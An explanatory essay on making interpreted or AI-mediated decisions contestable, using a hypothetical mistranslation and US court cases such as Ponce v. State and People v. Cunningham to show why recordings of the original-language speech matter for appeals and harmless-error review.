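# Making AI-Mediated Decisions Contestable Through Preserved Records

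## How courts treat a disputed interpretation

Courts, police forces, immigration offices and hospitals regularly make decisions about people whose words reach them second-hand. Human interpreters have long been the usual go-between, and AI systems now do some of the same work by translating speech, turning recordings into written reports and summarising interviews. In both cases the official acts on a version of what the person said, and that version can be wrong. Making such a decision contestable means giving the person a workable way to show the mistake and get the decision corrected. Courts have faced this problem for as long as they have used interpreters, and American appeal judges in particular have described in some detail what happens when a defendant complains that the interpreter made a mistake.

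In a hypothetical trial, prosecutors charge a man with theft after a guard stops him a few steps outside a shop with a coat he has not paid for. He speaks Spanish and almost no English. His defence is that he took a phone call, wandered out while talking and forgot about the coat. The prosecutor asks what he had been doing near the till. He answers "Pretendía pagar", which means "I intended to pay". The interpreter confuses the Spanish verb *pretender* with the English "pretend" and tells the jury, "I was pretending to pay." The verdict depends on whether he meant to steal the coat. The jurors take his answer as an admission that he did, and they convict him.

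The man's Spanish words are the source, meaning what a person said or wrote in the original language and form. The interpreter's English sentence is the rendering, the version of the source that reached the other side. If a speech-translation program replaced the interpreter, the wrong word would do the same damage. The conversation would then be an AI-mediated exchange, a communication in which an AI system translates, transcribes, summarises or acts between a person and whoever decides about that person.

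### The interpretation is the evidence

If the man finds a new lawyer for his appeal and she orders the transcript, she will find the false sentence in English and none of the Spanish. Norton Tooby's *Criminal Defense of Immigrants*, a manual for defence lawyers, warns that the court reporter's transcript contains the questions and answers only after interpretation into English. In Saint Lucia, a statute published by the Attorney General's Chambers allows whoever transcribes a witness's non-English answers to write them down only in the interpreter's words.

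Tooby advises counsel to bring a tape recorder. If the Spanish is on tape, another interpreter can later translate it independently to check the first version, and a court can compare the two. In Commonwealth v. AdonSoto, the court itself told police to record.

A Spanish-speaking juror might have caught the slip, but judges tell such jurors not to act on what they hear. The Massachusetts model instruction *Use of an Interpreter* (2019) requires jurors who understand the witness's language to disregard what the witness says in it and rely on the English "even if you think the interpreter has made a mistake". The drafters' note states the principle as "The interpretation is the evidence" and cites Commonwealth v. Chicas, a 2019 decision of the state's highest court. The safeguard against error comes before the testimony, when the Massachusetts *Guide to Evidence* (2025) requires an interpreter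 to be qualified and to swear or affirm to make a true translation.

This has a reason, though it would sound perverse to the man with the coat. A bilingual juror who corrects the interpreter in the jury room is in effect giving unsworn evidence to eleven people who may be unable to check it. No lawyer is there to question her and no reporter writes down what she says, so if she is the one who misheard, nobody will ever know.

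In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), the rule affected who could sit on the jury. Brooklyn prosecutors were trying Dionisio Hernandez for attempted murder, and their main witnesses would need an interpreter. The prosecutor removed two bilingual potential jurors with peremptory challenges, which normally require no stated reason. Hernandez objected that they had been removed because of their ethnicity, which the Constitution forbids. The prosecutor replied that he doubted the two could accept the interpreter as "the final arbiter" of what the witnesses said, because they had looked away and had promised only to try.

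Six justices upheld the conviction. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of them, accepted the explanation as race-neutral and noted that a judge could also excuse a juror who seemed unable to accept the official translation. Hernandez reasonably replied that any honest bilingual juror would have hesitated. Kennedy answered that even if the prosecutor's criterion removed many Latinos, that effect alone would not prove an intent to exclude them. But he called it "a harsh paradox" that someone can learn English well enough to serve on a jury and then lose the seat for knowing a second language.

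His opinion also describes an incident in an earlier trial, United States v. Perez. A juror named Dorothy Kim asked the judge about a Spanish word that the interpreter had translated as "bar" but that she thought meant restroom. The interpreter told her that jurors were to listen to the English. The transcript records Kim's reply as "You're an idiot", though she later explained that she had said "it's an idiom". She still lost her place on the jury. Her question was useful, however, because further questioning of the witness settled the point, which an instruction to the jury could not have done. The witness made clear that none of the conversations at issue had taken place in a restroom.

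Kennedy suggested a compromise in which Spanish-speaking jurors could discreetly tell the judge about any concerns with the translation. Nobody had proposed this at Hernandez's trial, and the justices did not require it. Because *Hernandez* was about jury selection, the justices took the rule about interpreters for granted and did not have to decide whether it was a good one.

### The duty to object

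Because jurors must keep quiet about interpretation errors, American courts make the defendant responsible for raising them. A judge who hears of a mistake while the witness is still on the stand can have the question asked again in a minute, whereas after the verdict the remedy is usually another trial. Judges also worry that defendants will withhold objections as a tactic. In *Ramirez v. United States* (2005), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals repeated a warning from older cases that letting a defendant stay silent until the verdict, and only then complain about the translation, would be "an open invitation to abuse".

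Efrain Ramirez, a maintenance worker from El Salvador, testified through an interpreter about a violent encounter with a woman in her apartment. One of his two lawyers and one of the two prosecutors spoke Spanish, and between them they caught four errors. Ramirez said that a colleague was working with "me", but the interpreter said "us". He described a bed cover as bunched up, but the interpreter said something unclear about "one place in the middle". The interpreter translated *baño*, which can mean either "shower" or "bath", sometimes as one and sometimes as the other. When the prosecution asked about the sheets, Ramirez answered both that there were none and that he had not seen any, but the interpreter passed on only the second answer. Each time, the judge let the lawyers clear the matter up with further questions. The jury acquitted Ramirez of assault with intent to commit a sexual assault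 and convicted him of assault with a dangerous weapon.

On appeal, Ramirez argued that four errors should have prompted the judge to look into the interpreter's competence again without waiting for a request. The appeal judges disagreed because the errors were minor, both sides had accepted the corrections, and nobody had asked for more. Ramirez also argued that worse errors might have gone unnoticed. The judges called this purely speculative, which is understandable because two of the lawyers in the room understood his Spanish. But they mention in the same footnote that his lawyer had tried and failed to get tapes of the trial to check. The argument was speculative at least partly because he had no tapes to test it against. Ramirez's employer testified through a Korean interpreter, and the judges name nobody who could have checked the Korean.

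Errors came to light in much the same way in *Andrade v. United States* (2014), a stabbing case decided by the District of Columbia Court of Appeals. One interpreter translated a Spanish word meaning "to prick" or "to stab" as "punch," then corrected it, and the colleague who took over told the judge about the error. The prosecutor noticed that part of another answer was missing. The judge eventually asked the interpreters' office not to send one of the interpreters back. Each correction depended on someone present who knew both languages.

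The man with the coat has nobody like that. He knows what he said but cannot follow the English, and his lawyer cannot compare the English with the Spanish. Tooby lists signs that a lawyer without the language can watch for, such as an answer that does not fit the question or a rendering that sounds like a summary. "I was pretending to pay" fits the question and is about the right length, so a listener has very little to object to.

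Objecting to an interpretation at trial may not be enough either. In *People v Chowdhury* (2020), Mohammed Chowdhury asked the New York Appellate Division, First Department, to overturn his conviction by a Bronx jury for attempted murder and his 18-year sentence. After the prosecution's first round of questions to one witness, doubts arose about whether the interpreter was translating word for word, and the judge reminded the interpreter to do so. The defence asked for a mistrial, which would have ended the trial without a verdict. The judge refused but offered to reopen the questioning. The defence declined, did not ask for a new interpreter, and did not object when the same one continued through cross-examination. The appeal judges counted these choices against Chowdhury.

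The prosecution complained about the translation of a second witness's testimony, while the defence insisted that it was accurate. The appeal judges therefore treated Chowdhury's later claim about that witness as abandoned, or as lost because the defence had not objected. They added that the claim would have failed anyway, because on the record before them he had not established a "serious error in translation" or shown prejudice, which in law means the harm an error did to a party's case, usually an effect on the outcome. The judges mention no recording of the witness's own words, and without one it is hard to see how he could have established such an error.

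### When a proved mistake upsets a verdict

Suppose the man with the coat can prove what he said because his lawyer happened to record it. He still does not automatically get a new trial, because an appeal court will ask whether the mistake mattered. If it did not affect the outcome enough under the applicable test, it is a harmless error and the conviction stands. American courts use several tests, which differ partly in who carries the burden of proof, the duty to establish a disputed point. The party with the burden loses if the evidence is missing. The wordings below are federal. State courts may apply their own rules to errors of state law, but they must use the federal test when the error violated the federal Constitution.

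The ordinary test for whether a trial error requires overturning a conviction comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946). Prosecutors had charged 32 people with a single conspiracy to obtain housing loans by fraud, but their evidence proved at least eight separate conspiracies, linked only by one broker. The lower court thought the defendants so plainly guilty that the mistake could not matter. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. It held that an appeal court must ask how the error affected the jury's decision, not whether the jury was right or whether enough evidence remains without the error. The judges must overturn the conviction if they cannot say "with fair assurance" that "the judgment was not substantially swayed by the error", or if they are left in "grave doubt".

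Under the opinion, the burden of proof depends on the type of error. The party seeking a new trial bears it for merely technical errors, while the party defending the verdict bears it for errors whose natural effect is to do harm. In later federal practice, the government must persuade the court that the error was harmless if the defendant objected in time.

The coat case shows how this test might apply if a clerk who knew Spanish had alerted the defence lawyer, the lawyer had objected immediately, and the judge had wrongly let the English stand. The only dispute was over what the man intended, and the jury heard what sounded like a confession. It is hard to imagine a judge saying with fair assurance that this made no difference. The answer would be less clear if a camera had filmed him cutting off the security tag. The appeal judges could not uphold the conviction merely because the film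 was sufficient to convict, but they might conclude that the word "pretending" had very little effect compared with the film.

A stricter test applies to breaches of the Constitution. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chapman v. California* (1967), the prosecutor had repeatedly told the jury that the two defendants' refusal to testify counted against them, which penalised them for using a constitutional right. The justices held that a court can excuse a constitutional error only if it can declare it "harmless beyond a reasonable doubt". The side that benefited from the error, in practice the prosecution, must prove this. The test still applies, and *Harmless Errors* (2026), an article in the Harvard Law & Policy Review, describes it as a judgment that courts make on the trial record. In an interpreted trial, that record is normally in English only.

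Whether one wrong word amounts to a constitutional breach is open to argument. Chowdhury argued that he was denied his right to confront witnesses and to have a fair trial, and in *Ramirez* the judges accepted that a defendant without effective interpretation may be unable to present a defence. Neither case produced a ruling that a single mistranslation is enough. If it were, the man with the coat would be in a stronger position, even with the film of the security tag against him. Under *Chapman*, the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the false confession did not help to convict him. That test is stricter than the one in *Kotteakos*, so a court could overturn a conviction that it would narrowly uphold under *Kotteakos*.

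In the likelier version of his story, nobody objected, so he faces plain error review, the stricter test that usually applies in US appeals when nobody raised the point at the time. The standard account is in *United States v. Olano* (1993), a U.S. Supreme Court case in which the trial judge had let two alternate jurors sit in on the jury's deliberations without objection from the defence. The appellant must show that there was an error, that it was "plain", meaning clear or obvious, and that it affected substantial rights, which normally means that it affected the outcome. In *Greer v. United States* (2021), the Court described the required effect as a "reasonable probability" that the outcome would have been different without the error. The burden on prejudice moves from the government to the defendant. Even if the defendant meets it, the appeal court should step in only if leaving the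 error alone would seriously damage the fairness, integrity or public reputation of the courts' work.

With the tape, the man has a decent case. The mistake is very obvious to anyone who knows Spanish, and because the trial was about intention, there is a reasonable probability of a different verdict. But he has to persuade the court on each point, and even then the outcome is at its discretion. He would probably lose if the film of the security tag were in evidence.

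The man with the coat might try to escape the stricter test. Under the federal rules, a defendant loses a claim by staying silent only if he had "an opportunity to object", and a man who could not follow the English can fairly question whether he had one. *Greer* does not settle this. The justices there refused to make an exception for a defendant who argued that objecting would have been futile because the law at the time was against him, but he did not claim that he had been unable to understand the words. A court might still answer that the man with the coat had a lawyer, who could have brought a second interpreter. If the lawyer had expressly accepted the translation, the man's position could be worse. The justices in *Olano* distinguish forfeiture, which is failing to claim a right in time, from waiver, which is giving up a known right on purpose. After a waiver there is no error left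 to correct.

*Andrade* shows how much an objection changes the test judges apply. The prosecutor told the defendant that he was not going to "hide behind translation", and repeated the jibe in closing argument. The defence did not object to these remarks, so the judges asked whether the harm was so clear that it endangered the fairness and integrity of the whole trial. The defence had objected to one disputed line of questioning, about Andrade's talks with his lawyer, and for that the judges used the "fair assurance" wording. Andrade lost on both, but the test for the remarks about his use of an interpreter was harder for him to meet.

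A few errors require no proof of harm. American lawyers call them structural because they affect the framework of the trial itself. Classic examples are trial without a lawyer and trial before a biased judge. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Weaver v. Massachusetts* (2017) gives three rationales: the right may protect something other than the accuracy of the verdict, the effects may be too hard to measure, or the error may always make a trial unfair. The man's lawyer would presumably argue the second, that no one can tell how one word affected twelve jurors. That argument would very probably fail, because judges routinely make that kind of estimate about wrongly admitted evidence, and in the cases described above they treated translation errors as ordinary mistakes in an otherwise working trial. Canadian judges have been more generous, notably in *R. v. Tran*, where no proof of harm was needed.

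Complaining late can make it harder to win relief, even for a structural error. Court officers kept the public, including Kentel Weaver's mother, out of the courtroom during two days of jury selection for his Massachusetts homicide trial. His lawyer did not object, and the jury convicted him. Five years later, Weaver argued that the lawyer should have objected. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that the closure had violated the Constitution but still required him to show prejudice or a fundamentally unfair trial, because an objection at the time would have let the judge open the courtroom or explain the closure. Weaver could not show either.

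All of these tests apply only after someone has proved that there was an error. Without the tape, the man with the coat would have only his own word against an English transcript in which he appears to confess, and he would never get to argue about "fair assurance" or "reasonable doubt".

### Audit trails and contestability

He lacks an audit trail, which is a set of time-ordered records from which someone can reconstruct an exchange and the decision based on it. For his trial, this would mean audio of the Spanish, the interpreter's English, timestamps matching the two, and a note of who was interpreting.

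An audit trail does not give him contestability, an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered and corrected. In *Weaver*, the conviction stood even though nobody seriously doubted that the courtroom had been closed. A person with excellent records may still be too late to object or unable to meet the burden of proof. The man also needs somebody who can make the second rendering and a court willing to look at it.

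An honest and complete explanation of how jurors reached a verdict can make the verdict look better than it is. One of the jurors, asked why they convicted, could truthfully answer, "He told us he was only pretending to pay." Hearing that explanation in Spanish would help the defendant, because he would know at once that something had gone wrong, but he would still have to prove it.

Human oversight, in which people watch a process and can step in, is also not the same as contestability. The judge and the lawyers on both sides of his trial could all interrupt, but none of them could understand him. Oversight worked better in *Ramirez* because two of the lawyers could follow the original speech while he was speaking. But when Ramirez later wanted to find out what they might have missed, he could not get the tapes.

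## Ponce v. State, where a recording undid a guilty plea

In 1999 Victor Ponce pleaded guilty to a drug offence in an Indiana court through a Spanish interpreter. The court recorded the hearing and still had the recording when he challenged the plea a decade later. In *Ponce v. State of Indiana* (2014), the Indiana Supreme Court threw out the plea because the interpreter had garbled the judge's explanation of his rights.

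Prosecutors charged Ponce with two counts of delivering cocaine within a thousand feet of a school, and he agreed to plead guilty to one. Pleading guilty means giving up a trial, so the judge must first make sure the defendant understands what that involves. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Boykin v. Alabama*, the record must show that the defendant knowingly gave up the rights to avoid self-incrimination, have a jury trial and confront their accusers. This time, the defendant was the one relying on an interpretation of the judge's English.

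The court appointed Christina Castillo to interpret. She was not certified because Indiana did not yet certify court interpreters. The judge told Ponce to speak up if he did not understand the words and asked whether he could follow the conversation through the translator. Castillo interpreted both remarks accurately, and Ponce indicated that he could follow. The judge then recited the rights correctly in English, Castillo spoke to Ponce in Spanish, and he answered that he understood. Anyone reading only the English transcript would have found nothing wrong with the hearing.

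Ten years later Ponce, acting without a lawyer, petitioned for post-conviction relief, a separate proceeding for challenging a conviction after the ordinary process has ended. A lawyer amended the petition in 2011. At the hearing in May 2012, the judge acknowledged that Ponce still needed a translator for legal terms.

Ponce called Christina Courtright, a certified court interpreter. She had listened to the recording and made a chart that set the judge's English beside the English equivalent of Castillo's Spanish. The State did not dispute her version. An abridged text of the opinion, *Ponce v. State* (2014) in Case Clips, a weekly publication that the Indiana courts' own staff prepare for judges, includes the comparison. These are the main parts of it:

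| What the judge said | What Castillo told Ponce, put back into English |
|---|---|
| the right to "a public and speedy trial by jury" | the right to "another—another judging [unintelligible] speedier" |
| "the right to face all witnesses against you" and to "cross-examine these witnesses" | a right "to see those who have the witnesses", and also to ask "if it's all right" |
| "you cannot be compelled to make any statement or testify against yourself", but may stay silent | "until that date you cannot make other oaths against yourself", but can stay silent |

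The interpreter roughly conveyed the right to remain silent but never mentioned a jury, and it is hard to guess what Ponce thought "another judging" would be.

Courtright was translating the interpreter's Spanish back into English so that a judge who didn't know Spanish could read it. A second rendering is slightly different, because it is an independent version of the same source, made later to check the first. The recording made a second rendering possible too, but it did not help Ponce. When the judge asked whether Ponce read, wrote and understood English, he said "Lo entiendo, y lo hablo un poco", and Castillo reported that he understood a little and spoke a little. In their opinion, the justices translated the answer as "I understand it, and I speak it a little", which makes his English sound better than Castillo's version did. They were still unwilling to infer from one polite sentence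 that he could follow an explanation of his legal rights in English.

### Who had to prove what Ponce knew

Ponce had lost twice before he reached the state's supreme court. The judge who heard his petition called the interpretation "poor", and the intermediate appeal court called it "defective". But both concluded that Ponce had known which rights he was giving up, partly because he had never told the court that he did not understand.

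All five justices of the Indiana Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Robert Rucker, who wrote the opinion, asked what would have happened if the judge had spoken Castillo's words directly to Ponce. He doubted any appeal court would hesitate to declare that Ponce had not received the required advice. He called it "a distinction without a difference" that the words came from the court's interpreter instead of the judge.

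This test is useful because a judge can apply it without deciding how good an interpreter Castillo was in general or what Ponce was thinking. The judge can read the right-hand column of the chart as if it were the transcript and check whether it contains the advice the law requires. The column did not contain that advice, so Ponce had met his initial burden.

Rucker held that this shifted the burden of proof to the State, which could still save the plea by proving that Ponce had known about the rights anyway. The prosecution also carries the burden in constitutional harmless error, but there it has to prove that a mistake did not contribute to the verdict, rather than what the defendant knew. The State could use evidence from outside the hearing. Rucker cited an earlier Indiana case, *Youngblood v. State*, in which the judge had given no advice about these rights, but the plea survived because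 the defendant's lawyer testified to having explained them beforehand.

The State had evidence that looked similar. Before the 1999 hearing, Ponce had signed two plea agreements that set out his rights, both in English. His lawyer at the time testified that he had discussed the rights with Ponce through another translator. But that translator did not testify, and the lawyer did not say what the translator had told Ponce in Spanish. The lawyer admitted that his own Spanish was too weak to judge whether the translator was conveying the concepts. He believed that Ponce had understood because of Ponce's "level of contentedness" afterwards and because Ponce had no more questions.

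The justices concluded that this proved only that a translator had "relayed something to Ponce". The State was relying on an earlier interpretation to make up for the bad one, but nobody could describe what the earlier translator had said. That translator may have explained everything perfectly, but the State had the burden of proof by then, so it lost because the evidence was missing. If Ponce had been required to prove that nobody had ever explained the rights to him properly, he might have lost for the same reason.

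The justices vacated the plea and sent the case back for further proceedings. They did not find Ponce innocent. By then, the State's case against him had been idle for almost fifteen years.

### Why "I understand" proves little

Rucker based his answer to the lower courts on the Indiana Supreme Court's *Diaz v. State of Indiana* (2010). Efren Diaz had pleaded guilty to two methamphetamine felonies in January 2005. A few weeks later, after the local newspaper reported the plea, he wrote to his lawyers with the help of other inmates. He had questions about the plea and thought there had been problems with the interpretation. He later claimed he had meant to plead guilty to only one charge.

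The State pointed out that Diaz had repeatedly told the judge he understood the interpreter. Chief Justice Randall Shepard replied that a person can "understand perfectly" an interpreter "who tells you the wrong thing". Diaz relied on the interpreter for English, so he could confirm that the Spanish made sense to him but not that it matched the English.

Courtright reviewed the recording in this case too. According to the Indiana Court of Appeals' *Efren Radillo Diaz v. State of Indiana* (2013), she concluded that the interpreter, Beatrice Lara, had told Diaz to answer "yes" to the judge's questions, which was another reason to distrust his answers. An English transcript doesn't show whether an answer was the defendant's own or supplied by the interpreter.

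Courtright had made a chart for Diaz too, but the judge hearing his petition refused to admit it. The State had objected that it was hearsay, broadly an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. The Indiana Supreme Court held that excluding the chart was a mistake because an expert may use a visual aid to illustrate her conclusions, and the justices thought such a chart "nearly inevitable" in a dispute about interpreting. The State argued that the exclusion was harmless, since Courtright could still describe the main problems aloud. The chart in Ponce's case shows why that is a poor substitute. A judge who knows no Spanish can see the problem by reading "another judging" next to "trial by jury," but has very little to weigh when an expert testifies only that some words were omitted and others mistranslated.

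The justices ordered the trial court to commission its own translation of the plea and sentencing hearings, rather than adopt Courtright's version, and then reconsider the case. Shepard compared this to appointing independent psychiatrists when there is reason to doubt a defendant's fitness for trial. This is a sensible precaution when one side has hired the only person who has compared the two languages, and it also means a defendant's claim need not depend on whether the judge trusts his expert.

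The new translation hurt Diaz's case. It confirmed that Lara's work was poor, and the Indiana Court of Appeals accepted that she had been unable to translate even the word "jury". But the translation also showed that she had asked Diaz whether he understood that he was going to jail "for both charges", and that he had said yes. This time his answer counted against him, because the recording had preserved the question in the language he heard it in.

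The State also had a better witness in Diaz's case than it would have in Ponce's. Josephine Navarro, who interpreted for Diaz's lawyer, testified that she had translated the plea agreement for Diaz before the hearing. She had no formal training as an interpreter, and the judges mention no recording of that meeting, but Diaz had no complaint about her work. The judges say the agreement explained that Diaz was giving up a jury trial, but they do not say that Navarro told him about the other two *Boykin* rights. They upheld the plea a year before the decision in Ponce's favour, in an opinion marked as having no value as precedent, and might not have done so afterwards.

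### Getting hold of the recording

Courtright could make her charts only because someone let her listen to the hearings. A woman named Suarez had more difficulty getting a full record of hers. In 2006, at her first court appearance, she pleaded guilty without a lawyer and through an interpreter to criminal conversion, a minor property offence. She received a suspended sentence of 365 days and a year's probation. When she asked for the transcript three years later, it contained only what had been said in English.

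Her new lawyer, a native Spanish speaker, got permission to listen to the recording and found that the interpreter had not passed on all of Suarez's answers, and that Suarez and the interpreter had talked to each other without anyone translating for the judge. Suarez asked for a copy so that an independent certified interpreter could translate the Spanish parts. The State did not object, and the court agreed.

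According to *Suarez v. State* (2011) in Case Clips, the court changed its mind at the next hearing and told the parties that the English transcript was the only one available and that nobody could listen to the recording. The State suggested that the parties obtain a copy, or bring an interpreter to listen in the courtroom under supervision. The court still had the recording intact, but it refused both suggestions and added that letting the lawyer listen had not been "an appropriate concession".

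The appeal judges reversed the refusal, and by then the State agreed with Suarez. The judges held that the Spanish parts were relevant to her petition, that nobody had claimed they were confidential, and that the recording was a public court record. The lower court had to give her access, either by handing over a copy or by supervising an interpreter while she listened.

The part of this reasoning that depends on relevance would help some defendants less. Suarez could show that the Spanish was relevant because her lawyer had already heard it and could describe what was wrong. A defendant whose lawyer speaks no Spanish, or whose judge never allows that first visit, has only an English transcript that shows no sign of a problem. The ruling that the recording is a public record would help that defendant more than the relevance argument, because it does not require anyone to suspect a particular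 sentence.

Access also depends on the court having kept the recording. At the time, an Indiana rule required courts to keep recordings of felony cases for 55 years and of misdemeanour cases for ten. In *Damron v. State* (2009) in Case Clips, a court had broken that rule by destroying the tape of a felony plea after ten years, and the defendant still lost. The judges applied *Hall v. State of Indiana* (2006), an Indiana Supreme Court decision also written by Rucker, which held that a defendant whose plea record has disappeared must still prove that he did not receive the advice. Damron could not remember the details of his hearing. Ponce filed his petition ten years after his plea, so if his court had also destroyed felony tapes after ten years, his would have been gone around the time he needed it.

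The retention rule had a gap that matters particularly for interpreted hearings. As the judges in *Damron* quote it, the rule required the court to keep the recording if nobody had prepared and filed a certified transcript. A transcript is a fair replacement for the recording when a hearing is entirely in English, but at Suarez's hearing that wording might have allowed the court to file a transcript of the English and throw away the only record of the Spanish. The Indiana Supreme Court's *Order Amending the Rules of Criminal Procedure* (2023) deleted the rule and left two other court rules to cover the subject.

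### An error with a list to check it against

Indiana judges have kept using the method from Ponce's case. In *Bautista v. State* (2021), an interpreter had translated Israel Bautista's constitutional rights as "the rights of your consultation" and told him that the State had to "teach" that he was guilty. Instead of telling him that he had the right to confront the witnesses against him, the interpreter said he could "ask questions and call witnesses in this case". The Indiana Court of Appeals vacated his plea to two counts of child molesting because the interpreter had not conveyed that one right, as The Indiana Lawyer reported in *Faulty translation voids man's guilty plea in PCR appeal*.

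Bautista's chart was better than the one in Diaz's case because it also included the interpreter's Spanish. Diaz's chart had columns for the judge's English, the English equivalent of the interpreter's Spanish, and the place in the transcript. One certified interpreter prepared Bautista's chart, and Courtright checked the English translation and agreed with it. Because the chart included the Spanish, the State could have asked a third interpreter to check their work. The courtroom interpreter had also worked at Bautista's meetings with his lawyer, so the State would have had trouble arguing that he had heard a better explanation there.

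In all these plea cases, the judges knew what the defendant was supposed to hear. Indiana's current criminal rules list this information, including the charges, the rights given up, the possible sentences and, for people who are not US citizens, the possible effect on their immigration status. Anyone with an accurate translation can check it against the list for omissions. If one of the three *Boykin* rights is missing, the defendant meets his initial burden without estimating what difference the omission made. The justices never asked whether Ponce would have insisted on a trial if Castillo had interpreted the rights correctly. Omitting one of the other items matters less. In Diaz's case, the Indiana Court of Appeals pointed to a state statute under which a lapse that violates no constitutional right undoes a plea only if it prejudiced the defendant.

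Testimony has no such list, so the man with the coat cannot show that "I was pretending to pay" leaves out something the law required him to say about the till. A recording would prove the mistranslation as firmly as it did for Ponce, but he would still have to argue about how much that sentence mattered to the jury.

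## People v. Cunningham, where the missing recording decided the appeal

In *People v. Cunningham* (1996), a Michigan rape case, the interpreter's mistakes were plain from the English transcript, whereas Ponce had needed a recording to show his interpreter's mistakes. The appeal judges still had to decide whether the mistakes had done any harm. Judge Wahls concluded that nobody could tell without a recording, and the court ordered a new trial.

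The complainant, a woman from Thailand, testified through an interpreter that Cunningham had raped her five or six times. Cunningham testified that she had consented. The jury convicted him of one count of first-degree criminal sexual conduct and acquitted him of three others. Wahls mentions no other evidence about consent, so the case seems to have depended largely on which of the two the jurors believed. They could understand her testimony only through the interpreter's English.

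### An interpreter who answered for the witness

The defence lawyer, Delling, could tell that something was wrong without knowing the complainant's language, presumably Thai. When he asked her which days she was talking about, she and the interpreter had a long conversation, and the interpreter then answered only "before". Delling complained, and the interpreter explained that the complainant was confused and needed help understanding the question.

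Later Delling asked how many times the complainant had had sex with "Keith", presumably Cunningham. The reply was, "I don't think it's more than ten times." Delling said that the witness did not know for sure and told the interpreter to ask her. The interpreter replied, "I'm not, I don't know for sure," and then, "Oh, you want me to ask her?" She may not have put the question to the witness at all.

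Interpreters normally speak in the first person, as though they were the witness, so "I don't think" could have been a faithful rendering of the complainant's answer or the interpreter's own estimate. The typed transcript doesn't show which, because it labels all these replies "A". Judge Hood, dissenting in *People v Kejjan* (2024), describes a better transcript, from a Michigan hearing for an Arabic speaker named Ali Kejjan. The reporter used one label for answers that came through the interpreter and another for those Kejjan gave directly in English.

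Delling objected to particular exchanges and asked for a mistrial, which the trial judge refused. Wahls held that the refusal was wrong. He wrote that an interpreter must translate each question and answer, and that it is not her job to clear up an answer that makes no sense. He quoted a warning from an 1889 Michigan decision that once an interpreter starts conversing with a witness, "no one can tell how far the testimony is reliably genuine".

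The interpreter may well have meant to help by explaining a confusing question, as a considerate bilingual friend would. But a cross-examiner needs to know that the witness is confused so he can rephrase the question, and the jurors need to know so they can decide for themselves what her confusion means.

### From a bad interpretation to a new trial

Wahls's argument for a new trial has three premises:

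1. The inadequate translation of the cross-examination denied Cunningham his constitutional right to confront the witness against him.
2. When an error violates the Constitution, the prosecutor must show that it was harmless beyond a reasonable doubt, which is the *Chapman* test.
3. Nobody can determine whether this error was harmless without a recording of the cross-examination, and nobody made one, although the defence had asked for it.

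If all three are true, the prosecutor could not meet the burden and the conviction had to fall.

The right to question a witness does little good if somebody else answers, so bad translation can deny a defendant the right to confront a witness. A prosecutor might dispute this, because nobody had stopped Delling from asking anything, and Wahls relied on a case about restrictions that keep the jury from hearing facts relevant to a witness's bias or credibility. I don't think this argument would cover every mistranslation. The man with the coat would have more trouble with it because his interpreter passed on every question and answer and got one word wrong.

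The prosecutor carried the burden of proof partly because Delling had objected. In Michigan, as in the federal courts, a defendant who doesn't object at trial usually faces plain error review. Hood pointed out that this rule works badly for people who need interpreters. Kejjan went through his whole trial without an interpreter, although two courts had ordered one, and his lawyer never raised the issue. Hood reasoned that a defendant who understands too little English to take part in his trial probably understands too little to object that he has no interpreter. The majority nevertheless upheld Kejjan's convictions.

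The claim that nobody could tell whether the error was harmless needs more support than Wahls gave it. Judges often decide that an error was harmless by looking at the rest of the evidence, which Wahls did not discuss. If Cunningham had admitted in a letter that the complainant refused him, for example, a court might not have needed her exact words. Still, a small change in how she came across could plausibly have mattered, because consent was in dispute and the jury had acquitted on three counts.

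A tape would also have settled less than Wahls implies. It would have captured the long conversation that the interpreter rendered as "before", and a second interpreter could have said whether that was a fair summary. But it would not have contained an answer to a question the interpreter never asked. When she spoke from her own memory of earlier testimony, there was nothing to translate, so the prosecutor might have lost on those exchanges even with a perfect recording.

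If Cunningham had carried the burden instead, he would almost certainly have lost. He would have had to show that the untranslated words would have helped him, and he had no way to learn what they were. The same uncertainty in the transcript would have counted against him. The New York Appellate Division, First Department, rejected Chowdhury's claim for much the same reason.

Wahls said that harmless-error analysis applied in *Cunningham*, so Hood went too far in reading the case as strongly suggesting that the error was structural. The Michigan Court of Appeals later cited Wahls's opinion for applying harmless-error analysis in *People of MI v Shou Yu Chen*, which treated deficient translation as non-structural. A tape would at least have given the prosecutor a chance to show that the error was harmless. But if a court never records foreign-language testimony, and the other evidence is as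 thin as it seems to have been here, Wahls's reasoning leads to a new trial almost as reliably as a structural error would.

The ruling also hurt the complainant, who might have to testify about the same events again because of a missing tape she had no control over. That seems to me a strong reason to make the tape. The defence request may have mattered too, since an appeal court could easily blame a defendant for a gap he never tried to fill. The Pro Bono Desk Manual's *Challenging Interpreter Competence* advises lawyers to ask for an audio recording if they cannot get a second interpreter to monitor the first, but warns that a court might not allow it.

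### How the tapes saved a conviction in Torres

In *People v. Torres* (1985), a California heroin case, police still had tapes of the sale and of a phone call in which an informant allegedly arranged it with Torres, the defendant. The prosecution gave the jury English transcripts, but the translator did not testify. Judge Martin held that this was an error because the defence could not question the translator about their qualifications or the translation's accuracy. He found the error harmless beyond a reasonable doubt and upheld the conviction.

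Martin relied on the testimony of a police officer named Carrasco, who said the translations were accurate. She had spoken Spanish since early childhood, was present for the conversations, and had listened to both tapes. The defence could have challenged the translations when she testified or hired an expert to make a second translation, but it did neither. Martin contrasted this with an earlier case, *People v. Johnson*, in which the defence had offered the investigating officer's testimony about significant translation errors.

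Carrasco was not an ideal person to check the translation, since she belonged to the police force that had investigated Torres, and Martin mentions no training in translation. The tapes still make the ruling easier to accept, because the defence could have had them translated again. Its failure to identify a single wrong word is some evidence that the translation had no important errors, although a lawyer short of time or money might not have looked. Cunningham's inability to say what the complainant had really answered was not evidence that the translation was accurate, because he had no way to find out.

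The *Torres* tapes recorded a suspected crime rather than a court interpreter at work, but they served the same purpose that a courtroom tape would have served for the prosecutor in *Cunningham*. A record can help uphold a decision as well as overturn it, so the side that expects to win also has a reason to want one.

Martin also described a lighter burden for defendants. In *People v. Carreon*, the same California court had held that a defendant who needed a defence interpreter but went without one must show prejudice, but that "informed speculation" was enough. Cunningham could probably have met that test without a tape, because the transcript contained plenty of material for such speculation.

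### An interpreter who knew the complainants

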